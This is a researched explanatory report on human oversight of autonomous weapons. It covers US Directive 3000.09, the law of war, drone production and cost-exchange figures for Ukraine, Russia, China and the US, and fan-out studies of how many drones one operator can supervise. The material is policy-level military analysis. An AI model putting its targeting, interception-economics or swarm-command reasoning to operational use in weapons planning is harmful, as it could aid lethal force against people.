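# Human supervision of autonomous weapons when one side can build far more of them at far lower cost

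## What do the rules on autonomous weapons require of people?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US rules on such weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s, including simple ones such as the guns that protect warships from incoming missiles. Newer designs can use image recognition to search an area for a tank and attack it. Governments broadly accept that a person must answer for what such a weapon does. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that the states discussing these weapons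 under a UN arms treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed in 2019 to retain human responsibility for decisions on the use of force. Those states have not agreed on what the responsible person has to do.

Suppose a force has a thousand armed drones and fifty trained operators, and a rule requires people to exercise judgement over the use of force. If the rule means that an operator must look at each target and approve the attack, the force has too few operators to use most of its drones. If it means that a commander must decide where, when and against what kind of target the drones may go, the force can launch far more of them. Crews in Ukraine have little spare capacity to check more targets. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts three to six people behind a single strike by a first-person-view (FPV) drone,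 a small drone that a pilot steers through its onboard camera and that often carries explosives on a one-way flight. At that rate, fifty people could fly about eight to sixteen drones at once.

Many FPV drones are attritable, meaning cheap enough that the owner expects to lose many. Analysts use the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spent to make it. A side that is short of weapons can ration them and still check every target, but a side with more weapons than people to check targets must leave some weapons idle, train more people, or let each human decision cover more weapons. Whether the rules allow that last option depends on their exact wording, which public debate often gets wrong.

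### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussion sorts weapons by a person's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it does this without anyone needing to watch. Companies, legal scholars and the White House all use these terms (DiNapoli, *The End of the Loop*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the three terms to the Pentagon's categories: semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous.

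Terms such as "human in the loop" describe a person's role while the weapon is operating, but not what that person decided before launch. In the War on the Rocks article *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) suggested that it may be time to drop these terms because they falsely imply that someone oversees the weapon continuously.

Two other terms are more useful when the number of weapons matters. Per-strike approval means a person approves each target before the weapon attacks it. For example, an operator judges that a truck on the screen is military and permits the attack, then must decide again for the next truck. Mission-level approval means a person approves the release of weapons within set limits of place, time and target type, and the weapons select targets within those limits. A commander might send forty drones against armoured vehicles in one valley between noon and two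 o'clock. Nobody checks the individual vehicles before the drones hit them, but the commander is accountable for the decision to send the drones.

If people must approve each strike, an army needs more of them as the number of targets grows. If they approve whole missions instead, it needs more only when it runs more missions. Showing that no army can approve a thousand strikes an hour would not refute the claim that a person must be responsible for releasing the weapons.

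### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012. According to Human Rights Watch, no other country had published so detailed a policy at the time. The department reissued the directive in January 2023, and the White House ordered a further update in June 2026.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override. (The 2012 version said "human operator". The 2023 version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.) A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

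Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends partly on what counts as a specific target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a particular model of tank does not. An operator who marks six tanks parked at a crossroads and sends drones at them has used a semi-autonomous weapon, with one decision for six targets. A commander who sends the same drones to look for any tank of that model has used an autonomous one. A human can therefore be "in the loop" in the Pentagon's sense without approving each strike. The semi-autonomous category also doesn't require anyone to watch the weapon after launch. It includes fire-and-forget missiles that switch on a seeker late in the flight, provided that crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets.

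The boundary between targets chosen by a person and targets chosen by the weapon can become unclear during a mission. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted by aerial reconnaissance twenty minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive, and the drones hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected. An operator could resolve this for one drone with a live video link, but nobody could for several hundred drones with a jammed link, so the ambiguity affects forces with many cheap weapons most.

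The central requirement for both categories is that designers build the weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The reissue left this sentence unchanged (CNAS, 2023). The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called the word flexible and said the right level could differ between weapons, types of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. Judgement here means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it.

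Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The directive partly addresses who decides by assigning named senior officials to verify that the level is appropriate before a new autonomous weapon goes forward. But the objection about the level is correct, because the directive sets no number of weapons per operator, minimum time for examining a target or maximum swarm size.

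Many of the other rules concern whether the weapon will do what people expect. Testers must establish that it works as intended in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. It must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. Operators need an interface that clearly shows which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, and the armed services must certify their training. Software changes after fielding require further tests. The limit on time and area matters most here because it comes close to describing mission-level approval, in which the commander's intention sets the bounds and the weapon has to stay inside them.

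The Department of Defense also requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have examined the weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, nor do certain operator-supervised defences against saturation attacks, which use more weapons at once than the defence can engage.

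Officials approve a type of weapon, and an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, intended targets or operating environment change substantially. The quantity ordered does not trigger a new review, so the services may buy a hundred or a hundred thousand under the same approval.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. A war against an enemy with far more drones would be an obvious reason to request a waiver. The waiver is a loophole, as Human Rights Watch argues, but a narrower one than it may sound. Senior officials no longer have to check and approve the weapon, although the design requirement on human judgement, the testing duties and the obligation to follow the law of war still apply. Under the defence authorisation act for 2026, the department must also notify Congress of any waiver. It is hard to tell how much the review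 has restrained in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a department spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through it, and an official who declined in January 2023 to discuss individual weapons.

### The promise that officials make

The directive does not ban any weapon, as Horowitz told reporters on the day it was reissued (Breaking Defense, 2023). He explained to Defense One (2023) that the directive's listed exemptions are from senior review and do not define what the services can or cannot do. The directive also does not require approval for each strike.

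Defense Department officials often tell the public that policy will always keep a human in the loop. A contributor to Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) had lost count of the panels and conferences where someone from the department said so. The phrase had never appeared in department policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Some officials have been more exact. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told The Washington Times (2024) that he no longer thought it was possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, but that someone would always be accountable.

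Practice can be stricter than the rule. The Altius drones of the US company Anduril can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but its chief executive said in 2023, according to Just Security, that an operator still made the final decision on each attack. A US commander could not lawfully switch such a drone to full autonomy just because the fighting was going badly. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode meant to work autonomously, and it forbids commanders to modify a weapon or use it beyond the exemptions without specific approval.

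### The law that governs the attack

Horowitz argued to Schneider that people stay involved in battlefield decisions because of the law of war and the Pentagon's separate guidance on the use of force, not because of the directive. Those rules govern the decision to attack with any weapon, from a bow and arrow to a drone, while the directive governs how the department develops and fields weapons. The directive's stated scope is a little wider than he described, since it also covers the use of weapons, but it requires little of people deciding whether to attack beyond taking care and obeying the law.

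Three rules of that law matter most. Distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. Precautions require those who plan and carry out an attack to take feasible steps to verify the target, limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

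None of these rules mentions an operator at a screen. They bind people, and in the US view a person can comply with them at launch if he or she knows enough about what the weapon will encounter. That becomes harder as the mission grows. A commander who sends one drone against a tank on an empty road can estimate the civilian harm, but one who sends three hundred drones over a town for six hours has to estimate harm to people who have not arrived yet. The law therefore allows a commander to approve a whole mission. It restricts how large and how loosely defined that mission can be, but sets no numerical limit.

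Schneider objected that legal duties offer little comfort if a department's leaders ignore them. Horowitz replied that this would be a problem with the Pentagon and the law, whatever the weapon. He is right that autonomy does not create the problem, but a careless commander can do more damage when one decision releases hundreds of weapons.

### Meaningful human control

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a special role in upholding the law of war, defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does, as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Its 2021 position paper says that after a person activates the weapon, its sensors match something in the surroundings to a general target profile, which triggers the strike. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and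 place of the attack. A commander who moves from approving each strike to approving whole missions gives up much the same choice and knowledge.

Many states and campaigners want a treaty that requires "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and require meaningful human control in the use of all others. The US directive contains neither ban, and it allows even autonomous weapons that target people, subject to senior review. Human Rights Watch prefers the word "control" because it covers the physical act of restraining a weapon as well as the thinking behind that act. US delegates have repeatedly objected to the word in multilateral meetings, and the 2023 reissue of the directive removed several references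 to it.

As Just Security observes, the campaigners' term is no less ambiguous than the Pentagon's. On a strict reading, a person would have to approve each strike, so the force with fifty operators could use only a few of its thousand drones at a time. On a looser reading, a commander could release many drones into a small area for a short period, as long as someone could still call them back. The directive partly supports this recall condition, because it incorporates the department's AI principles, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But it does not limit approval to weapons that a person supervises in flight.

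## How large are the gaps in cost and production?

Ukraine builds millions of small drones, Russia builds tens of thousands of long-range attack drones, and the United States has only begun to buy small attack drones in bulk. The published figures should be read with caution because they mix actual output with factory capacity, government orders and government goals. Most come from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons to both impress and alarm donors.

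| Country and class | Figure | What it measures | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, FPV drones, 2025 | about 3 million | expected deliveries | defence minister |
| Ukraine, all drones, 2026 | over 7 million | target | deputy defence minister |
| Ukraine, FPV drones, 2026 | over 8 million a year | capacity | security council |
| Russia, Shahed-type drones, August 2026 | about 5,800 a month | estimated output | Ukrainian military intelligence |
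| Russia, drones, 2026 | over 100,000 | order | Ukrainian military intelligence |
| United States, small attack drones, 2026 | 30,000, with about 60,000 to follow | orders and planned orders | Pentagon |

### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine was on track to receive three million FPV drones in 2025, nearly two and a half times the 2024 total, according to Zadorozhnyy's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025). The target of seven million for 2026 covers drones of every kind, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Мільйони дронів за рік* (2026). More than 160 companies make FPV drones, and the security council puts their combined capacity above that target, as *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026) reports. Money may limit production more than factory space does. Andriy Tkachuk, a Ukrainian army major and political scientist, said in 24 Kanal's *Украина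 планирует произвести 7 миллионов дронов в 2026 году* (2026) that Ukrainian firms could build almost 20,000 drones a day, but that it was unclear whether Ukraine could pay for them.

In October 2026 the defence ministry announced that deliveries had reached almost 3.7 times their level in the same period of 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). The increase suggests that the factories are filling real orders, but it can't be used to calculate a yearly total. Multiplying three million by 3.7 gives about eleven million, far above the ministry's own target. Deliveries in 2025 may have risen late in the year, in which case a comparison with its earlier months would overstate growth for the full year.

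Russia's best-documented strength is in its Geran drones, which are based on Iran's Shahed, fly long distances one way and explode on arrival. In August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was making about 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones and 2,800 propeller-driven Geran-2s a month, according to UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia* (2026). At that rate, Russia would make about 70,000 a year. Nobody has independently verified the jet-drone estimate, as El Español's *Rusia fabrica 3.000 drones Geran-4 y Geran-5 al mes* (2026) notes, but it fits other evidence that Russia is expanding production.

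Other Ukrainian estimates are higher. In October the same intelligence agency gave NV a figure of 10,000 drones a month (*Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*, 2026). Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026) reports that the agency also put Russia's order for the year above 100,000. Trud's *Мащабно производство* reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, has said Russia can make 404 Shahed-type drones a day and wants to reach 1,000. At 404 a day, Russia would make about 12,000 a month. Decoys may explain some of the difference between the estimates, since Russia sends cheap ones along with the armed drones and Syrskyi did not say whether he had counted them.

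Launch counts provide a rough check on estimates of Russian production. Ukraine's air force counted about 4,450 long-range drones in January 2026, a record 8,150 in May and nearly 5,000 in July, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's HUR reveals size of Russia's Geran attack drone stockpile* (2026). Russia had about 6,200 Gerans in stock in August. These numbers are consistent with output of 5,000 to 10,000 a month. If Russia had steadily built 12,000 armed drones a month, its stockpile would probably have been much larger.

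Output may grow further, as *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked documents about a carbon-fibre plant that could supply bodies for 28,000 more drones a year. Syrskyi said the two countries were now level in production of the other drones used in the war. Neither side therefore seems to have a clear lead in FPV drones, for which approving each strike takes the most labour.

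### China's civilian factories

China does not publish totals for military drone production, but its civilian industry gives some idea of its capacity. In *Mass Precision Strike*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Bronk and Watling (2024) found no competitive alternative to the small scouting drones made by the Chinese company DJI. NATO countries made comparable drones, but they cost more for the same quality. DJI had economies of scale from dominating the worldwide civilian market, and heavy financial support from the Chinese government. Bronk and Watling argued that civilian buyers in NATO countries were subsidising the development of Chinese military drones.

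China also makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries and rare-earth magnets, which small electric motors need. Its rivals would therefore have to replace Chinese parts just when they most wanted to increase production. The Pentagon is trying to move its drone supply chains to the United States, and Ukraine's security council says Ukrainian firms now make components domestically.

Not all of China's civilian drone output should be counted as potential military output. A factory that makes camera drones could switch to scouts and FPV drones fairly easily, because they use similar frames, motors and batteries, although the military versions also need explosives and radios that can cope with jamming. Switching to Shahed-type drones would be harder, because each weighs about 200 kilograms and needs an engine, a large warhead and navigation for a flight of hundreds of kilometres. Bronk and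 Watling suggest a range of about ten kilometres for a cheap scout, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. China could probably outproduce anyone in small drones, but in a war over Taiwan most of them would be useless until ships or aircraft carried them across the strait.

### What the United States has bought and what it has asked for

The Biden administration's Replicator initiative set a goal of acquiring thousands of attritable drones, particularly for the Pacific. The Pentagon has since absorbed it into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

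The Pentagon now buys small attack drones through Drone Dominance, a $1.1 billion programme that picks suppliers in competitions called Gauntlets. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) reports that by early June 2026 the department had ordered only 20,000 of a planned 30,000 drones. One company, Neros, had shipped its full order of 2,400, and nine others had shipped about 560 between them. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands* reports that officials said soon afterwards that they had ordered all 30,000 and would order 60,000 more. In September, Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026) confirmed that the department planned to buy about 60,000 from the winners of the second competition. The programme is meant to field more than 200,000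 drones by 2027 and to cut the price of each from $5,000 to about $3,000. If Tkachuk is right about capacity, Ukrainian factories could build the first American order in a day and a half.

The budget request for 2027 is far larger, but reports that put it at "about $54 billion" for autonomous warfare conflate several totals. Breaking Defense reports a request of $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million in 2026. Only $1 billion of that is in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, lists the $53.6 billion as "Drone Dominance" in its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), a label easily confused with the $1.1 billion purchasing programme. Of the $53.6 billion, $39.2 billion is for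 autonomous systems and $14.4 billion is for defences against them. A separate total of $54.0 billion, for autonomous and remotely operated systems across the department, includes the $39.2 billion but leaves out the defences.

Much of this money would not buy drones. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* puts purchases of unmanned systems at $16.9 billion, with $13.5 billion going to logistics and smaller sums to personnel and to software that lets machines work together. Congress had also not approved the reconciliation money by mid-October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that the House had passed a budget resolution allowing $60 billion for defence through reconciliation, far less than the $350 billion the administration wanted. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027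 Defense Spending Bill* reports that a House committee had included $1 billion for the group in its regular spending bill. The request is good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but not of how many drones it will have in 2027.

### The cost-exchange ratio, worked through

For a single attacking drone, the cost-exchange ratio is:

**(interceptors fired × price of each interceptor) ÷ price of the attacking drone**

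The cost ratio is the defender's cost divided by the attacker's, so a ratio above one means the defender spends more. Bronk and Watling put the Iranian Shahed-136 at $30,000 or more and Russia's hardened version at about $80,000. Trud, citing Business Insider, gives a range of $20,000 to $70,000 for Shahed-type drones. The assumed defensive costs are a round $4 million for a modern Patriot missile and $3,000 for an interceptor drone. The $3,000 figure is about what Bronk and Watling give for a better-made FPV drone.

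| Defence | Against a $30,000 drone | Against an $80,000 drone |
|---|---|---|
| Two Patriot missiles, $8 million | 267 | 100 |
| Two interceptor drones, $6,000 | 0.2 | 0.075 |

Against the $80,000 drone, the defender spends $100 for every dollar the attacker spends if it fires Patriots, and about eight cents if it uses interceptor drones. This result depends little on the assumed prices. A defender that fires two interceptors at each drone breaks even when each interceptor costs half as much as the drone, or $15,000 to $40,000 here, and a Patriot costs at least a hundred times that.

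There are also too few Patriots. Firing two at every Geran that Russia is thought to build would take about 11,600 missiles a month. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes an increase over 2026 of only 3,648 Patriot and THAAD missiles for the whole year (THAAD is another US missile defence system). According to Trud, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that several of Ukraine's air defence systems had no missiles before a new delivery arrived. Firing Patriots at drones also leaves fewer to use against ballistic missiles, which few other systems can stop. Ukrainian intelligence told NV that Russia builds about 110 ballistic missiles a month.

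The United States faced the same concern in 2026, the year of its war with Iran. The Army requested more counter-drone equipment amid growing worry about firing expensive interceptors at cheap drones, according to ExecutiveGov. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that a $782 million investment supplied US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, with more than 24,000 counter-drone systems that year but only about 1,300 one-way attack drones. The Pentagon claims that such purchases are turning the cost-exchange ratio in America's favour. That may be true, but the number of systems delivered can't establish it, because the ratio depends on how many interceptors crews fire and at what. The larger sums don't isolate the cost of interception either. The House's $60 billion, for instance, covers both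 replacement munitions and the other costs of active conflicts.

Cheap interceptors can reverse the cost ratio only if they can catch the attacking drones. Ukraine has been using more of them, and British factories are due to build thousands of Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drones. But Russia has increased the speed of its drones. The early Geran-1 flies at up to 185 kilometres an hour and the Geran-5 at up to 600, according to Ukrainian intelligence. An interceptor that can catch a jet-powered drone will probably cost more than $3,000, though jet engines also make the attacking drones more expensive.

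### Why a cheap drone can be an expensive way to hit something

The cost ratio leaves out the value of the drone's target. Suppose a drone has a one-in-five chance of destroying a $100 million radar if nobody shoots at it. The expected loss is $20 million, so spending $8 million on two Patriot interceptors makes sense even at a ratio of 100. It would not make sense to spend that much protecting a $200,000 warehouse. As Bronk and Watling explain, cheap long-range drones appeal to attackers partly because they can be used on targets that would not justify a cruise missile. The defender must then either spread its air defences thinly or accept the losses.

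The price of one drone is also a poor measure of what an attacker spends to hit a target, because many drones are intercepted or miss. Russia launched 1,560 drones at Ukraine over 24 hours in May 2026, and Zelensky said that Ukraine intercepted 94 per cent of them, which would mean about 94 got through. If each drone cost $80,000, Russia spent roughly $1.3 million for every one that got past the defences. At $30,000 each, it spent $500,000. Decoys would lower those figures, and drones that got through but missed would raise the cost of each hit. The attack may still have been worth it to Russia because it used up Ukrainian interceptors.

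FPV drones show the same gap. Bronk and Watling priced one with an anti-tank grenade at $800 to $1,800, and Ukraine's general staff told them that only about one in five reached a target. Poor manufacturing, pilot error and jamming stopped the rest. Getting one drone to a target therefore costs $4,000 to $9,000. Destroying an armoured vehicle usually takes several hits, so if three are enough, it costs $12,000 to $27,000. That is still far less than a Javelin anti-tank missile, which costs about $170,000 but almost always destroys its target.

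The price advantage shrinks with more capable drones. Russia's Lancet carries a larger warhead about 35 kilometres and costs around $30,000. Bronk and Watling estimate that 20 Lancets, costing $600,000 in total, should stop an assault by a company with about ten armoured vehicles, since disabling four to six vehicles is normally enough. Four to six Javelins would cost $680,000 to about $1 million. On these numbers, the Lancet's range is a bigger advantage than its price, because a Javelin reaches four kilometres at most. They warn that adding a better warhead, a rocket motor and a stronger radio link would raise the price of such a drone to about $200,000, the same as existing missiles.

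Drones also depend on people and equipment that don't appear in the unit price. FPV teams often had to work 500 metres apart so that their radios did not interfere with one another, and jamming kept their drones on the ground for large parts of the day. Planners need up-to-date maps of radio interference, which in practice requires satellites that only states can afford. Software, sensors and radios need updating every six to twelve weeks to stay ahead of the enemy. Many cheap drones stockpiled in peacetime may therefore no longer work well when a war starts, so the ability to keep building new ones matters more than a large stock.

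Some of these 2024 figures are probably out of date. The drone that scored highest in the first US Gauntlet, the Ukrainian-designed Shrike 10 Fiber, receives its commands through an optical cable up to 20 kilometres long, so it has no radio link to jam. Tech Times reports that the soldiers who flew it had only two hours' training on each system. Terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon in the last part of its flight, also helps against jamming, and some Lancets already had it in 2024. Bronk and Watling complained then that people credited a $2,500 quadcopter with abilities that would cost at least $80,000. The Pentagon now expects to pay $3,000 to $5,000 for drones it calls AI-enabled. That label could mean anything from steadier flight to choosing targets, but basic guidance software now seems to be available for cheap drones.

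### Unit cost, rate of production and trained operators

Cheap drones, mass production and having too many weapons to supervise are separate problems, though people often treat them as one. A country can be ahead on one and behind on another.

Unit cost determines how many weapons a budget can buy. It matters most in a long war, when one side may run out of money or expensive interceptors. A poor country that builds weapons cheaply can impose heavy costs on a rich one, but only if its factories can deliver them in time.

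A side's production rate determines how quickly it can replace its losses. The United States could easily afford millions of drones at $3,000 each, but its suppliers had shipped only about 3,000 drones by early June 2026. Ukraine, by contrast, may not have enough money to use all its factory capacity. Neither shortage is caused by requiring a person to approve each strike, so relaxing that requirement would not increase production.

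The number of trained operators limits how many weapons a side can use at once. Seven million drones a year is about 19,000 a day. If each FPV crew has three to six people, in line with the CSIS count, and flies ten drones a day, Ukraine would need about 1,900 crews, or roughly 6,000 to 12,000 people on duty, which a large army can find. Flying all 19,000 in the same hour, with one drone per crew, would take about 58,000 to 115,000 people. Per-strike approval can therefore remain possible at high output, but it becomes difficult when a side launches many drones at the same time.

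How much large numbers strain human supervision also depends on the type of drone. A basic Shahed-type drone flies to coordinates that planners chose before launch, so people can select every target even if Russia sends a thousand drones in a night. Bronk and Watling note that such drones take too long to arrive to be practical against moving targets. Small drones that hunt vehicles and soldiers need a person or software to pick out the target during the flight. If a person must approve each strike, the number of these drones that a force can use depends on how many one operator can manage at once.

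## How many weapons can one person supervise?

A factory can roughly double its drone output by adding a second production line, but that doesn't increase operators' capacity to supervise the drones. In each hour of fighting, fifty operators can give 1,000 drones an average of three minutes of attention each, or 10,000 drones 18 seconds each. An army can train more operators, but training doesn't let one operator think through several targets at once. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) explains that people can switch quickly between complex problems but solve only one at a time, so the others wait in a queue.

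### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study teams of people and robots use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one operator can manage at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed estimating it from how long a machine can do without attention and how much attention it then needs. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the formula in its simplest form:

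**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working well again. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other machines the operator can serve while the first one works alone, and adding 1 includes the first machine in the total.

Suppose a drone can search for 180 seconds before it needs 20 seconds of its operator's attention. One operator can then supervise 180 ÷ 20 + 1, or 10, drones (the fan-out), so 1,000 drones need 100 operators.

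That is an upper limit. It assumes identical machines that work independently, and an operator who responds the moment one needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added the time that a machine spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another machine or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem:

**fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

If each drone waits 20 seconds per cycle, the fan-out falls to 5.5 (180 ÷ 40 + 1), and the same 1,000 drones need about 182 operators.

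Under per-strike approval, a drone's neglect time ends whenever it finds something it might attack. Better navigation software can't extend it beyond that point, and better sensors may shorten it by finding possible targets more often. The last row of the table shows what happens if each drone finds a possible target every minute.

| Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Drones per operator | Operators for 1,000 drones |
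|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 seconds | 20 seconds | none | 10 | 100 |
| 180 seconds | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 5.5 | 182 |
| 60 seconds | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 2.5 | 400 |

These are averages, and targets often appear in clusters. If ten drones reach a convoy together and each sends the same operator a request to strike a different vehicle, the operator will not get to the last request for three minutes. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in that time. An army that wants to approve every strike must therefore have enough operators for the busiest minutes, or accept that some targets will escape.

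The answer also depends on what counts as working "acceptably". Crandall and colleagues show that a higher performance standard shortens neglect time. An army can therefore raise its calculated fan-out by tolerating more mistakes.

Even with a fixed standard, the simple formula tends to overestimate how many machines one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich point out that operators who distrust a machine step in sooner than they need to, and that each machine takes more effort as the number grows, because the operator has to remember what all of them are doing. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separated the time a robot can actually work alone from the time its operator thinks it can. In tests, their model predicted fan-out better than the two most common models, which both overestimated it.

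### Four simulated strike aircraft

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting time in an experiment with 12 people, nine of them military officers or officer trainees. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew themselves, and the mission plan already contained their targets and routes. Participants had to change the plan when something unexpected happened, seven times in one half-hour session and thirteen times in the other.

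The software gave different participants different amounts of help. In three of the four versions, participants had to order each aircraft to arm and fire. In the fourth, the software did both once the rules of engagement allowed it, unless the participant vetoed within 30 seconds. Participants decided on routes, timing and whether to go ahead with an attack, but they did not have to find or identify targets.

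Including waiting time cut the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent in the busier session. Most of the waiting happened because participants didn't realise an aircraft needed attention. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. Some participants forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling, and others let one fly into a danger area. The version with the veto did best, but its predicted fan-out still fell by 36 per cent.

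More help from the software did not always lead to better results. One version warned of busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the experiment can't reliably rank the versions. The evidence that people fail to notice problems is stronger, because those failures caused the most waiting in both the quiet and the busy session.

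### One commander, a hundred vehicles

Field trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, produced a much higher number. Its OFFSET programme began in 2017 and, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight*, aimed to let small infantry units use large teams of air and ground robots in cities. Two industry-led teams brought swarms they had built to the final trial, in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), one team's account, concludes emphatically that one person can.

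The commander wore a virtual reality headset in a building and could not see the vehicles directly. On the main test days, one commander had between 81 and 93 real drones and ground robots, plus at least 30 simulated ones. Sensors recorded signs of effort such as heart rate, breathing and posture, and an algorithm used them to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. It classed the commander as overloaded in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates.

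Some features of the trial make this result look better than it is. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated the visual workload from a model of a different task, even though commanding the swarm depended heavily on looking. Two commanders shared the work on the shift with the most real vehicles, when the team lined up 140.

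The kind of decisions the commander made matters more than any of this. The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, or triggered the next phase of a plan the team had written before the mission. Software usually picked the vehicles. Adams told Oregon State University that a single human can't drive that many vehicles, and compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a similar approach in the other team's system, which was meant to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles by giving each order to many of them.

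Identifying the enemy was also far easier than in a real town. Printed codes represented fighters, civilians and bombs, and the vehicles looked up each code in a table, so nobody had to judge whether a person was a fighter. OFFSET is good evidence that one person can direct a hundred vehicles, but it did not test whether one person can approve targets for that many weapons.

The commanders' most difficult moments suggest that approving targets would have been much harder. One commander recalled feeling "red lined" when unable to trust the software to choose vehicles. On one shift, this commander had to pick simulated drones for launch, one at a time, from a list that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew nearby. This task was the closest the trial came to per-strike approval. The other commander's longest period of overload lasted just over four minutes,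 while the commander was trying to issue orders individually over a failing network.

More recent research has looked at swarms that change in size, as they would in battle when the enemy shoots drones down or reinforcements arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people online a series of seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Accuracy showed no clear pattern when the swarm grew or shrank by two or four drones between clips, but it fell when the swarm grew by eight or more.

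The viewers made no decisions about routes, tasks or targets, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of this kind of monitoring. The result is still a reason to be cautious about giving an operator a large batch of extra drones in the middle of a fight.

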